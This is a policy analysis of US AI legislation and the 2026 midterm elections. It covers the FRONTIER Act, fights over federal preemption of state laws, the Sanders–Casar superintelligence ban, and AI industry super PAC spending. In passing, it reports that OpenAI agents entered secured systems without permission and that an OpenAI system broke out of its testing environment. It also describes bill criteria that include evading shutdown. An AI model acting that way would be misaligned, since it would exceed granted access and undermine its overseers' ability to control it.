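The Sanders–Casar bill may have the opposite problem of covering too much. Its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, get into secured systems without permission, and keep running when a human tries to shut it down. Anthropic says Claude can already speed up AI research, and OpenAI's agents got into secured systems without permission in July. The ban could therefore apply to products already on sale if meeting one criterion is enough, though it might apply to nothing that exists if a model must meet them all.

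### Whether legislators cited the calls

*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026) includes statements from all six original sponsors of the act, which they introduced on July 23. None of the six mentioned Anthropic's post or Amodei's proposal for mandatory tests, though both had been public for weeks. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, instead cited the OpenAI system that had broken out of its testing environment, and said such incidents shouldn't "stay behind closed doors".

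Trahan had given another reason for joining Obernolte. Bullock reports that she was motivated by Anthropic's announcement in April of its Mythos model, which had unprecedented abilities in cyberattacks. So Anthropic influenced a legislator by disclosing what its model could do, two months before the company raised the option of a slowdown.

Ted Lieu linked the employees' letter to his kill-switch bill, but he had introduced the bill before the letter appeared, so the letter cannot have been his reason for writing it, though it gave him another argument for it. Press releases can also understate a company's influence, because legislators may leave out its warning to avoid appearing to act on its behalf.

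The calls were more prominent in September, when opponents of regulation used them too. On September 15, three days after Amodei's essay, Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that the industry's fears were overstated, then said of the companies, "They don't need the government to tell them to slow it down." Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) also quotes Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who rejected Trump's description of the danger as a hoax. Tillis wanted the industry to work out how to regulate itself first, and Congress could then put some of the results into law.

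Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, drew the opposite conclusion on the Senate floor that day. She asked her colleagues to stop saying that "the industry can do what it wants" and called for strong federal standards and independent testing. The essay had not yet made AI regulation urgent for Republicans, who controlled both chambers. Several Republican senators told Roll Call that their weekly policy lunch that day included no detailed discussion of the subject.

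The best sign of influence on the content of bills is the spread of one idea. Anthropic's June post was about recursive self-improvement. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk in July covered weapons, crimes committed without human oversight and loss of control, but not automated AI research. By late November at least four Democratic proposals dealt with it:

- Trahan's planned revision of the FRONTIER Act would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement.
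- Cantwell's framework would make developers report unsafe cases of it.
- Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill to prohibit models capable of it until Congress had put other safeguards in place.
- Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed wanted to ban it.

This is decent evidence that insiders changed what legislators worry about. Amodei was not the only influence, because Coxon's resignation and years of work by safety researchers pointed to the same danger. He also didn't control the remedy, since Khanna's plan includes criminal penalties for company employees who deploy unauthorized systems, and Amodei had asked for nothing like that.

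### How support for regulation becomes support for a weaker law

In March, nearly three-quarters of Americans already thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. Legislators can respond by voting for any bill that regulates AI, and few voters will compare it with the law it replaces. If Congress passes weak rules and bars states from having stronger ones, people who supported "regulation" may end up with less of it than before. A company can sincerely ask for a national law and still contribute to this outcome, because its request adds support for any national bill, including ones it would have written differently.

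The dispute over whether federal law should override state AI laws began well before companies called for a slowdown. After the Senate removed a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force that December to challenge such laws in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state rules that "impose undue burdens" (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*).

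The administration has also had some success against state AI rules without a federal statute. In February it told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican bill requiring safety plans and incident reports. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In May, Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law before any court had ruled on the Justice Department's suit against it (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)).

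Obernolte and Trahan rewrote their preemption clause between June and July, and Trahan has since proposed another change without him. The June draft would have suspended for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) called this a freeze. In a June 16 letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the clause in court to get other laws struck down. The July bill covers only outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risks. But its ban on state rules has no end date, although Roll Call and others kept describing it as a three-year ban.

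On November 19 Trahan proposed a third version, called *floor preemption*, in an outline without full legislative text. The federal law would set a minimum and override only weaker state laws. The Center for American Progress cites the Clean Air Act as a model because it lets states go beyond a federal baseline.

Suppose Congress passes the law in January 2027 and an accident in 2028 convinces Illinois that its audits are too weak. Under the June draft, Illinois could not strengthen them until 2030. Under the July bill, it could not strengthen them unless Congress changed the law. Under the November outline, it could do so immediately. A poll that asks only whether voters want AI regulated does not show which of these versions they prefer.

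The July bill could also leave a gap between state and federal rules. ARI pointed out that it would block state laws immediately, while the federal system of assessors would take years to build. The bill gives officials 180 days to write rules for licensing assessors, and gives large developers a year to publish their first frameworks and arrange their first audits. For much of that year, a company might have no duty under California or federal law to publish a safety framework. Whether that happens depends partly on how courts read the bill's ban on state laws that impose "new" obligations, which could be taken to spare existing ones. But the sponsors' summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets.

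On September 16, twenty organizations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders to say what they would accept. ARI (2026) published the letter, whose signatories range from Public Citizen on the left to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They wanted mandatory standards set by the government rather than the companies, compulsory independent evaluations, and a federal minimum that left states free to add rules. They described the companies' transparency agreements as progress that would "continue to fall short" without binding federal standards.

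The July version of the FRONTIER Act meets about half of these demands. It would require audits of large developers. Companies would write their own frameworks, but the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for them, so the government would set part of the standard. The bill clearly does not meet the demand on state law, but Trahan's November outline would. The letter may have contributed to that change. The Democrats' victory in the elections held between the bill and the outline may also have contributed, because it gave her less reason to compromise with Republicans.

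### The case for one national standard

Some supporters of preemption want strict rules. Bullock, who works on catastrophic risks, makes the best argument for a federal law. Illinois requires auditors to be competent, but the companies choose and pay them, and the state has no explicit power to write more detailed rules. Auditors would then compete for customers by being lenient. A federal agency could license auditors, check who funds them and exclude the lenient ones. California's law also lets companies comply by doing very little. Bullock's example is xAI, which published a bare and general framework although its founder often warns about superintelligence.

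A national law could also impose larger fines. A company that went 30 days without publishing its framework could be fined up to $1 million in California and up to $30 million under the FRONTIER Act.

Bullock thought the June draft would do more harm than good because its preemption was so broad. But he considered it a very reasonable compromise to give up state rules on auditing, transparency and incident reporting in return for robust federal rules on the same subjects. The July bill comes close to that exchange, so he would probably object to it less than ARI does. They differ mainly over how far to trust a federal agency that doesn't exist yet. A state that keeps its powers can act if the commerce secretary has no interest in the job. Bullock notes that the current secretary, Howard Lutnick, has been sceptical of AI safety concerns.

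Business groups emphasize the cost of complying with many different laws. In January a coalition led by a conservative advocacy group asked Congress to override some state laws temporarily while it developed a lasting framework (Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026)). Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) worries that states will define AI products differently and that small companies will withdraw from some states. CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that most of the sum is extra tax revenue, which depends on CCIA's assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI.

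The cost argument is reasonable for a small company that sells hiring software in fifty states. It is much weaker for frontier safety, where the rules cover only a handful of very large developers and the transparency requirements in California, New York and Illinois are nearly identical. The FRONTIER Act would also leave most other kinds of state AI law in place, so CCIA's estimate is of little use in judging the bill. Bullock's case for federal expertise is better, but a federal minimum would create the same agency and licences, though it would not assure companies that no state will ever require more.

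The companies that asked for national law disagree about state law. Amodei opposes broad federal preemption, and Anthropic has backed successively stronger bills in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts. According to Lau and colleagues, OpenAI's "reverse federalism" aims to get states to adopt a common baseline. A legislator who wants to do what the industry asks therefore has to choose between strengthening the standard with each bill and keeping it uniform across states.

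Some advocates of federal oversight would rather postpone deciding how to divide power with the states. Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026), a commentary from August, argues that Washington is focusing its political effort on federalism when other measures have wider support. It says a federal framework should be judged by whether it improves oversight, even if it leaves the states' role unsettled. Leaving that question open would have removed the biggest obstacle for many Democrats, but also what Republicans such as Obernolte most wanted from a deal.

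### Electricity moved and frontier safety waited

In late September, as the Senate began its last week before the elections, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) identified one AI measure that Congress could plausibly act on, a "relatively toothless" attempt to control what AI costs electricity consumers.

After the elections the Senate took up a broader bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would change federal permits for energy projects and direct regulators to protect consumers from the electricity and transmission costs of data centres. On November 9 senators voted 73 to 25 to advance it, with amendments and a final vote still to come. No frontier safety bill had got that far. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) recorded no further action by early September. It had 11 co-sponsors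 by mid-November.

The energy bill had political advantages that a warning from Anthropic could not provide. Voters see their electricity bills every month, and many were already fighting a data centre nearby. The bill also offers companies the faster permits they want in return for protecting consumers. Senators can support it without believing that AI could escape human control.

This supports Amodei's complaint that public anger is directed at data centres, but it doesn't show that the energy bill displaced a safety bill. The FRONTIER Act had its own difficulties with preemption, and Johnson, who controlled the House agenda, saw no need for government to slow the companies down. Congress would probably have put off frontier safety legislation just as long if senators had never taken up electricity prices.

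Chip exports were the other AI subject gaining support. In November, members of both parties tried to add restrictions on chip sales to China to the annual defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the push to a scandal at Nvidia. Amodei has long favoured such restrictions, which limit what Chinese developers can buy but place no safety duties on American developers.

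In July, two senators and nine representatives from both parties also introduced a small bill covering part of the companies' request for permission to coordinate. The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act addresses how antitrust law applies when companies share information about the risks of frontier models. Two months later, Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver that would also cover limits on development.

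### The Congress that meets in January 2027

Democrats will control both chambers, so their committee chairs will decide which bills get hearings. But Democrats will have only 56 Senate seats, so they will need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end debate on most bills. If Trump vetoes a safety bill, they will need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House to override him. The energy bill's 73 votes would have been enough to override a veto in the Senate.

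Trahan's revision shows the difficulty. Floor preemption would satisfy many Democrats and the people who wrote the September letter, but Obernolte had not agreed to it by the end of November, and Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without him. In its March framework, the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome" standard and opposed a new federal body with broad power to make AI rules, so each change that strengthens the bill makes Trump less likely to sign it. But he has more recently spoken of moderate safety regulations, and because he wants to override state laws, he may accept some federal duties in exchange. Democrats would then face the June bargain again, with more power to set its terms.

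The party also has to settle who writes the bill. Some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House committee on AI because it would reduce their authority. A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with more than two dozen members and chairs from both parties, plans to help write legislation, but a caucus cannot send a bill to the floor. Wiener, who will enter the House in January, wants independently verified safety standards with fines for violating them, which is closer to his vetoed SB 1047 than to the law he passed a year later.

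People who follow the subject closely disagree about how likely Congress is to pass a law. At a conference on December 1, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center did not expect a bill to become law within a year, and Schruers expected some progress but doubted that any law would be comprehensive (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Nat Purser, whose institute favours mandatory audits for frontier developers, told the Associated Press that she was more optimistic than a year earlier because the public was more engaged and state laws were putting pressure on Congress. That pressure would weaken if Congress or the courts overrode the state laws before a federal law took effect.

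States can act in the meantime. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's failed bill, plans to bring it back in the coming session. He would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and the states handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, but his bill covers catastrophic risks too because Congress has not acted on them. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would probably void the Utah bill's rules on safety plans and incident reports. Under Trahan's outline, those rules would survive if they protected people better than the federal ones.

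## What the 2026 elections show

Donors from the AI industry spent tens of millions of dollars to influence the congressional elections of November 3, 2026. They gave mostly to super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. People at companies that had called for a slowdown funded both sides of the debate over regulation.

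### The two networks and their donors

Leading the Future, a political network that started in August 2025, wants a single, light set of federal AI rules that would override stricter state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million. These gifts make up most of the $80.8 million the network raised, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in the writer Molly White's campaign finance tracker. The network has one super PAC for Democrats (Think Big), one for Republicans (American Mission), one for candidates who support data centres (Building the Future), and a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors.

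Its rival is Public First. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, set it up to help candidates who want to regulate AI, according to Gold's *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (2025). It also has a super PAC for each party, and most of their money comes from a nonprofit, Public First Action. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported in late June that Anthropic had given the nonprofit $20 million. By September, Anthropic had provided half of the nonprofit's $80 million, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, so it probably gave about $20 million more during the summer.

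Anthropic gave money to Public First Action on the condition that it not be spent on elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Yet by the end of September the nonprofit had given about $23 million to the two party super PACs, according to the donor lists in Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* and *Defending Our Values PAC*. If it kept to Anthropic's condition, that money came from other donors, most of whom the public cannot identify. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticized this secrecy. Anthropic's gifts may still have helped indirectly by paying for the nonprofit's other work, leaving more of its other funds for elections.

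Some employees gave under their own names. Amodei donated $1 million to Public First's super PAC, and several of his colleagues gave hundreds of thousands of dollars each. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* also lists $250,000 from a Google DeepMind employee and $5,000 from an employee of OpenAI, whose president was funding the other side.

Anthropic and Amodei funded a group that wants stricter rules, which fits their public calls for regulation, though Citation Needed notes that critics think those rules would benefit Anthropic's business. OpenAI's position is harder to interpret. Brockman gave his own money, not the company's, to Leading the Future, which wants a national law, as OpenAI does. But it spent more on defeating the author of New York's AI safety law than on any other race, although OpenAI says it wants national rules to build on such laws.

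Brockman, OpenAI's president, later backed out of a second $25 million donation after many OpenAI employees objected, NDTV Profit reported. This is the clearest case of AI company staff influencing the campaign. His withdrawal probably had little effect on the advertising, because *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future still had just over $20 million in the bank at the end. In October Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

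A third group, Guardrails Alliance, launched in June to counter groups like Leading the Future. It describes itself as workers and activists who want stronger AI rules. It spent far less than the two networks but put much of its money into close general election races, which the networks mostly avoided.

### What the advertisements were about

Many voters who saw the networks' advertisements could not tell that AI donors had paid for them. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that super PACs on both sides had generic names, such as American Mission and Defending Our Values. Leading the Future's first advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, called him a "Trump conservative" and mentioned American technology investment but not AI. In Illinois, AI and cryptocurrency groups told Democratic voters that their candidates would stand up to Trump, according to AP's *Cryptocurrency and AI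 industries tested their influence in Illinois* (2026).

The first advertisement against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, discussed regulation, warning of "dysfunctional bureaucrats" who would "crush innovation", as quoted in Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*. Later ones attacked him for having worked at the data company Palantir, even though the network behind them promotes the technology industry.

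The two networks sometimes took the same side. In the March Democratic primaries in Illinois, super PACs from both networks opposed progressives who wanted relatively heavy regulation of AI. So when a Public First candidate won, the winner was not always the candidate with the strictest position.

### Why the win rates mislead

NDTV Profit reported that 10 of the 17 congressional candidates that Public First backed won their elections, as did at least 41 of the 48 that Leading the Future backed, with two of the latter's races still undecided. That is a win rate of 59% for Public First, which wants stricter regulation, and at least 85% for Leading the Future, which wants light regulation.

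The difference is very weak evidence of what voters wanted, because Leading the Future mostly backed candidates in safe seats. Suppose a network supports 40 candidates with a 98% chance of winning each and eight with a 25% chance each. Even if its money has no effect, about 41 of the 48 should win.

White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, explains that a network would choose its candidates this way because a small donation to a near-certain winner buys or rewards loyalty and makes the network look powerful. Her tracker's *Election results* page, which combines AI and cryptocurrency money, shows that the groups got the primary result they wanted in 80 of 88 seats (91%). But only 72% of their primary money went to the winning side, because they spent much more on the contests they could lose.

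Both AI networks became more cautious during the year. They put $50.7 million into the primaries, but Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. He and the campaign finance observers he interviewed thought the groups had realized how unpopular AI was becoming. Leading the Future said instead that money has more effect in primaries because it can make a candidate known and shape their views on AI.

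It's also unclear how much the winners will do for their backers. Leading the Future spent about $1.1 million supporting Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, who then called for federal guardrails and said AI "could also destroy our kids". It spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who endorsed state AI rules that the network's donors oppose.

### The South Carolina Senate race

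Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham than on any other general election candidate. Trump had endorsed Graham, a South Carolina Republican, for the seat of her late brother, Lindsey Graham. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". News outlets' figures for the network's support of Graham range from $2 million to over $5 million, mainly because they counted different committees on different dates.

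- Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* gives "over $2 million", which covers American Mission alone.
- White gave nearly $4.1 million on the morning after the election, and NDTV Profit gave slightly more than $4.1 million. These totals include money from the August primary runoff.
- Stan gives $4.8 million for American Mission and Building the Future together. So does UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.
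- Citation Needed's tracker had reached $5.2 million for the same two committees by November 22.

The totals probably rose after election day because filings were still coming in. The last $0.4 million could instead be the $374,286 that American Mission had spent supporting Lindsey Graham, if the tracker combined the two candidates. The best estimate is about $5 million.

Leading the Future also entered this race when the seat looked safe. Democrats had not won a Senate election in South Carolina since 1998, and when Graham won her runoff on August 25, Axios' *Darline Graham wins South Carolina GOP Senate runoff* (2026) described her as heavily favoured. On September 16, four days after Amodei's essay, Leading the Future announced $2 million for Republican Senate candidates in several states, including Graham. It spent much more as her lead disappeared. Her defeat is good evidence that AI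 money could not save an unpopular party's candidate, but weak evidence that the money caused her to lose.

### Contests before and after the calls

If the calls to slow down helped candidates who favour regulation, those candidates should have done better after July and September than before. The best-known contests took place both before and after those dates.

| Contest | Date | Spending by AI groups | Winner |
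|---|---|---|---|
| Valerie Foushee against Nida Allam, Democratic primary, North Carolina | March, before every call | Public First: over $1.6 million for Foushee | Foushee |
| Alex Bores against Micah Lasher, Democratic primary, New York | June 23, after Anthropic's first post | Leading the Future: over $8 million against Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Lasher |
| Manny Rutinel against Gabe Evans, Colorado | November | Public First: $600,000 against Evans | Rutinel |
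| Scott Wiener, California | November | Public First: $3 million to a committee supporting him | Wiener |
| William Lawrence, Michigan | November | – | Lawrence |
| Don Davis against Laurie Buckhout, North Carolina | November | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Buckhout in her primary. Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her | Davis |
| Angela Gonzalez-Torres against Jimmy Gomez, California | November | Guardrails Alliance: over $1 million against Gomez, $300,000 for Gonzalez-Torres | Gonzalez-Torres |

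*A dash marks an unconfirmed detail.*

Foushee's primary shows that "for regulation" and "against regulation" describe some of these contests poorly. She co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI and has promised to demand federal transparency and technical standards. But Allam challenged her from the left, so Public First was protecting an incumbent from a progressive. NDTV Profit calls the result narrow, but *Dems made Big Tech a foil* says Foushee "sailed" to victory. If it was narrow, the $1.6 million might have made the difference.

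Bores, who wrote an AI safety law and campaigned on mandatory testing and a possible kill switch, lost to Lasher by about 39% to 35%. His defeat is the obvious counterexample to the idea that voters reward politicians who write such laws. But Lasher also had an AI safety platform, as well as the support of the retiring congressman and the governor, and at least $10 million from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* describes Lasher as the favourite throughout. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two AI companies interested in the seat, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

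Leading the Future may even have helped Bores at first. In *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Weigel (2025) reported that Bores was far from leading the field when the network made him its first target, and that the attack boosted his campaign. Public First also outspent Leading the Future in the race by nearly two to one. The result alone therefore doesn't show whether either network's money helped its side.

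Rutinel and Wiener, who had both written AI laws, won in November, after the calls to slow down. But they had qualified for the November ballot in June primaries, before the employees' letter and Amodei's September essay, and had built their reputations on AI well before that. Rutinel is the better evidence that a candidate can support AI regulation and win a competitive seat, because he made his record on AI central to his campaign and unseated a Republican, while Wiener's San Francisco district would have elected a Democrat in any case.

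Lawrence's election came closest to testing the demand for a pause. Crowell & Moring report that he centred his campaign on opposition to local data centres and also called for a pause on AI development. He won a district that had elected a Republican in 2024. Calling for a pause therefore did not disqualify a candidate in a competitive district, but his voters may have cared only about the data centres. Michigan also elected Abdul El-Sayed to the Senate after he had proposed banning superintelligence. A conservative AI group, Alliance for a Better Future, had spent just over $1 million supporting his opponent.

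### Exit polls and ballot measures

Two-thirds of voters said AI would harm society more than it would help, according to the NBC exit poll reported by NDTV Profit. In another widely quoted result, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress.

That wording makes the issue look more decisive than it probably was. It combines two subjects, so it would count a voter angry about a data centre's water use who had never heard of Amodei. It also combines "crucial" with "major", and voters could describe any number of issues as major. According to CBS News, about nine in ten said the same of government corruption and of the cost of living. When voters had to choose their most important issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

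Even voters who based their choice on AI could have voted for either party. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* found that most voters who opposed a data centre in their community backed Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed one, but they still voted mainly for Republican candidates. If AI was decisive for 5% of voters and they split 60 to 40 in favour of Democrats, it improved the Democratic margin by one percentage point, which would change the result only in very close races.

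Local ballot measures show public opinion more directly. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 measures, while NDTV Profit counts 43 cities that voted to restrict them. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours few restrictions, notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules and approval requirements. Such measures also tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organized, so a 98% success rate does not mean that nearly every American town would vote the same way.

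The measures are binding rules, and voters passed them without help from Congress or the companies. But they govern land, water and electricity, not which AI systems frontier developers may build. The vote also suggests that the hostility Amodei hoped to redirect was still strong after his essays.

Similar campaigns had succeeded a year earlier, in the state and local elections of November 2025, seven months before Anthropic's first post. Fortune (2025) wrote that critics of data centres had the advantage in those elections, and Weigel found that Democrats had won wherever they campaigned on limits to AI.

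### Candidates' use of the companies' warnings

Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia was the most prominent politician to use the warnings. In his victory speech, he said, "Tech titans build bunkers while warning the artificial intelligence they're creating risks human extinction." He seems to have accepted that the danger deserved attention but presented the people warning about it as hypocrites who would save themselves. He gave the speech after the vote, so it could not have affected the result.

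Accounts of the campaign describe other themes. According to Miller and colleagues, Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, drew on voters' unease about data centres. Andrews campaigned for online protections for children and phone-free schools. Foushee and McAdams talked about chatbots, transparency and children. All these candidates could have made the same case even if Amodei had never written about pacing.

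Journalists describe only a small selection of speeches and advertisements. A better test would be to search every candidate's advertisements for references to the companies' warnings and check whether the candidates who cited them beat expectations. But campaigns would have cited the warnings because their polling showed that doing so worked, so researchers would also need to show the advertisements to randomly chosen voters to measure the effect.

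### How much a national swing explains

Democrats did well almost everywhere in November, including in races where AI was a minor issue. Trump's approval rating was 38% in early exit polls, and about four in ten voters said they wanted to express opposition to him, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms*. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and voters were angry about prices and the war in Iran.

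Other big donors to Republicans also did badly. The Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, spent more than $558 million and lost its top five races, as The Straits Times' *US midterms* reported. Cryptocurrency groups spent $64 million trying to stop Sherrod Brown. With losses on that scale, candidates backed by AI money were likely to lose too. Republicans also lost Senate races in Iowa, Maine and Kansas, where the AI groups spent less than $1 million each. In Kansas they spent $81,000, and such a small campaign is weak support for White's suggestion that the group's advertisement didn't persuade voters there.

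A second explanation is that voters turned against the whole AI industry, including the companies asking for restraint. Most Republicans backed by either network lost in the closest races, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. Public First, which is associated with Anthropic, spent $960,000 helping Rhett Marques win a Republican primary in Alabama, but he lost the general election in a district that had been redrawn to favour his party.

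But the candidate's party predicted the result better than the donor did. Public First's Democratic candidates did much better than its Republican ones. Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Leading the Future had supported in his primary, kept his seat in a closely fought Florida district. If many voters had been punishing candidates for taking AI money, they should have punished him too. The networks' generic names would also have made it hard for voters to know which candidates to punish.

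Contests between two Democrats are more informative, because a swing towards the party cannot explain who wins them. Public First helped Foushee, who won in March, and Bores, who lost in June. In November, Gonzalez-Torres unseated Gomez, a fellow Democrat, in Los Angeles after Guardrails Alliance had spent more than $1 million against him. This result is the best evidence that public hostility to the AI industry lost candidates votes, but challengers beat incumbents for many reasons, and the group's spending does not prove that AI decided the race. The result is little evidence that the companies' calls helped, since Guardrails Alliance campaigns against the industry's influence.

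The claim that the calls helped candidates who favour regulation therefore has the least support of the three. Many of those candidates won in November, as it predicts, but so did Democrats generally, and the politics of data centres had favoured them a year before. The calls may have added a little by keeping AI in the news. The results do not rule out an effect of a percentage point or less, which would be nearly impossible to detect in them. They do count against the stronger claim that the companies made regulation unpopular by asking for it, since the best-known supporters of regulation won in November.

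People with a stake in the answer have drawn bolder conclusions. Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", and Representative Greg Casar called them an early sign of a much bigger upheaval. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, agreed that AI and data centres had hurt her party, and she is more persuasive because this was awkward for her to say. Even if they overestimate the effect, other politicians may believe them. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to be much more afraid of voters on this issue than of AI super PACs.

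Leading the Future can still get much of what it wants from a Congress like that. After the election, its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed to the Senate's 60-vote requirement, which lets 41 senators block a bill. The network has mostly supported candidates in safe seats, and it plans to spend again in 2028.
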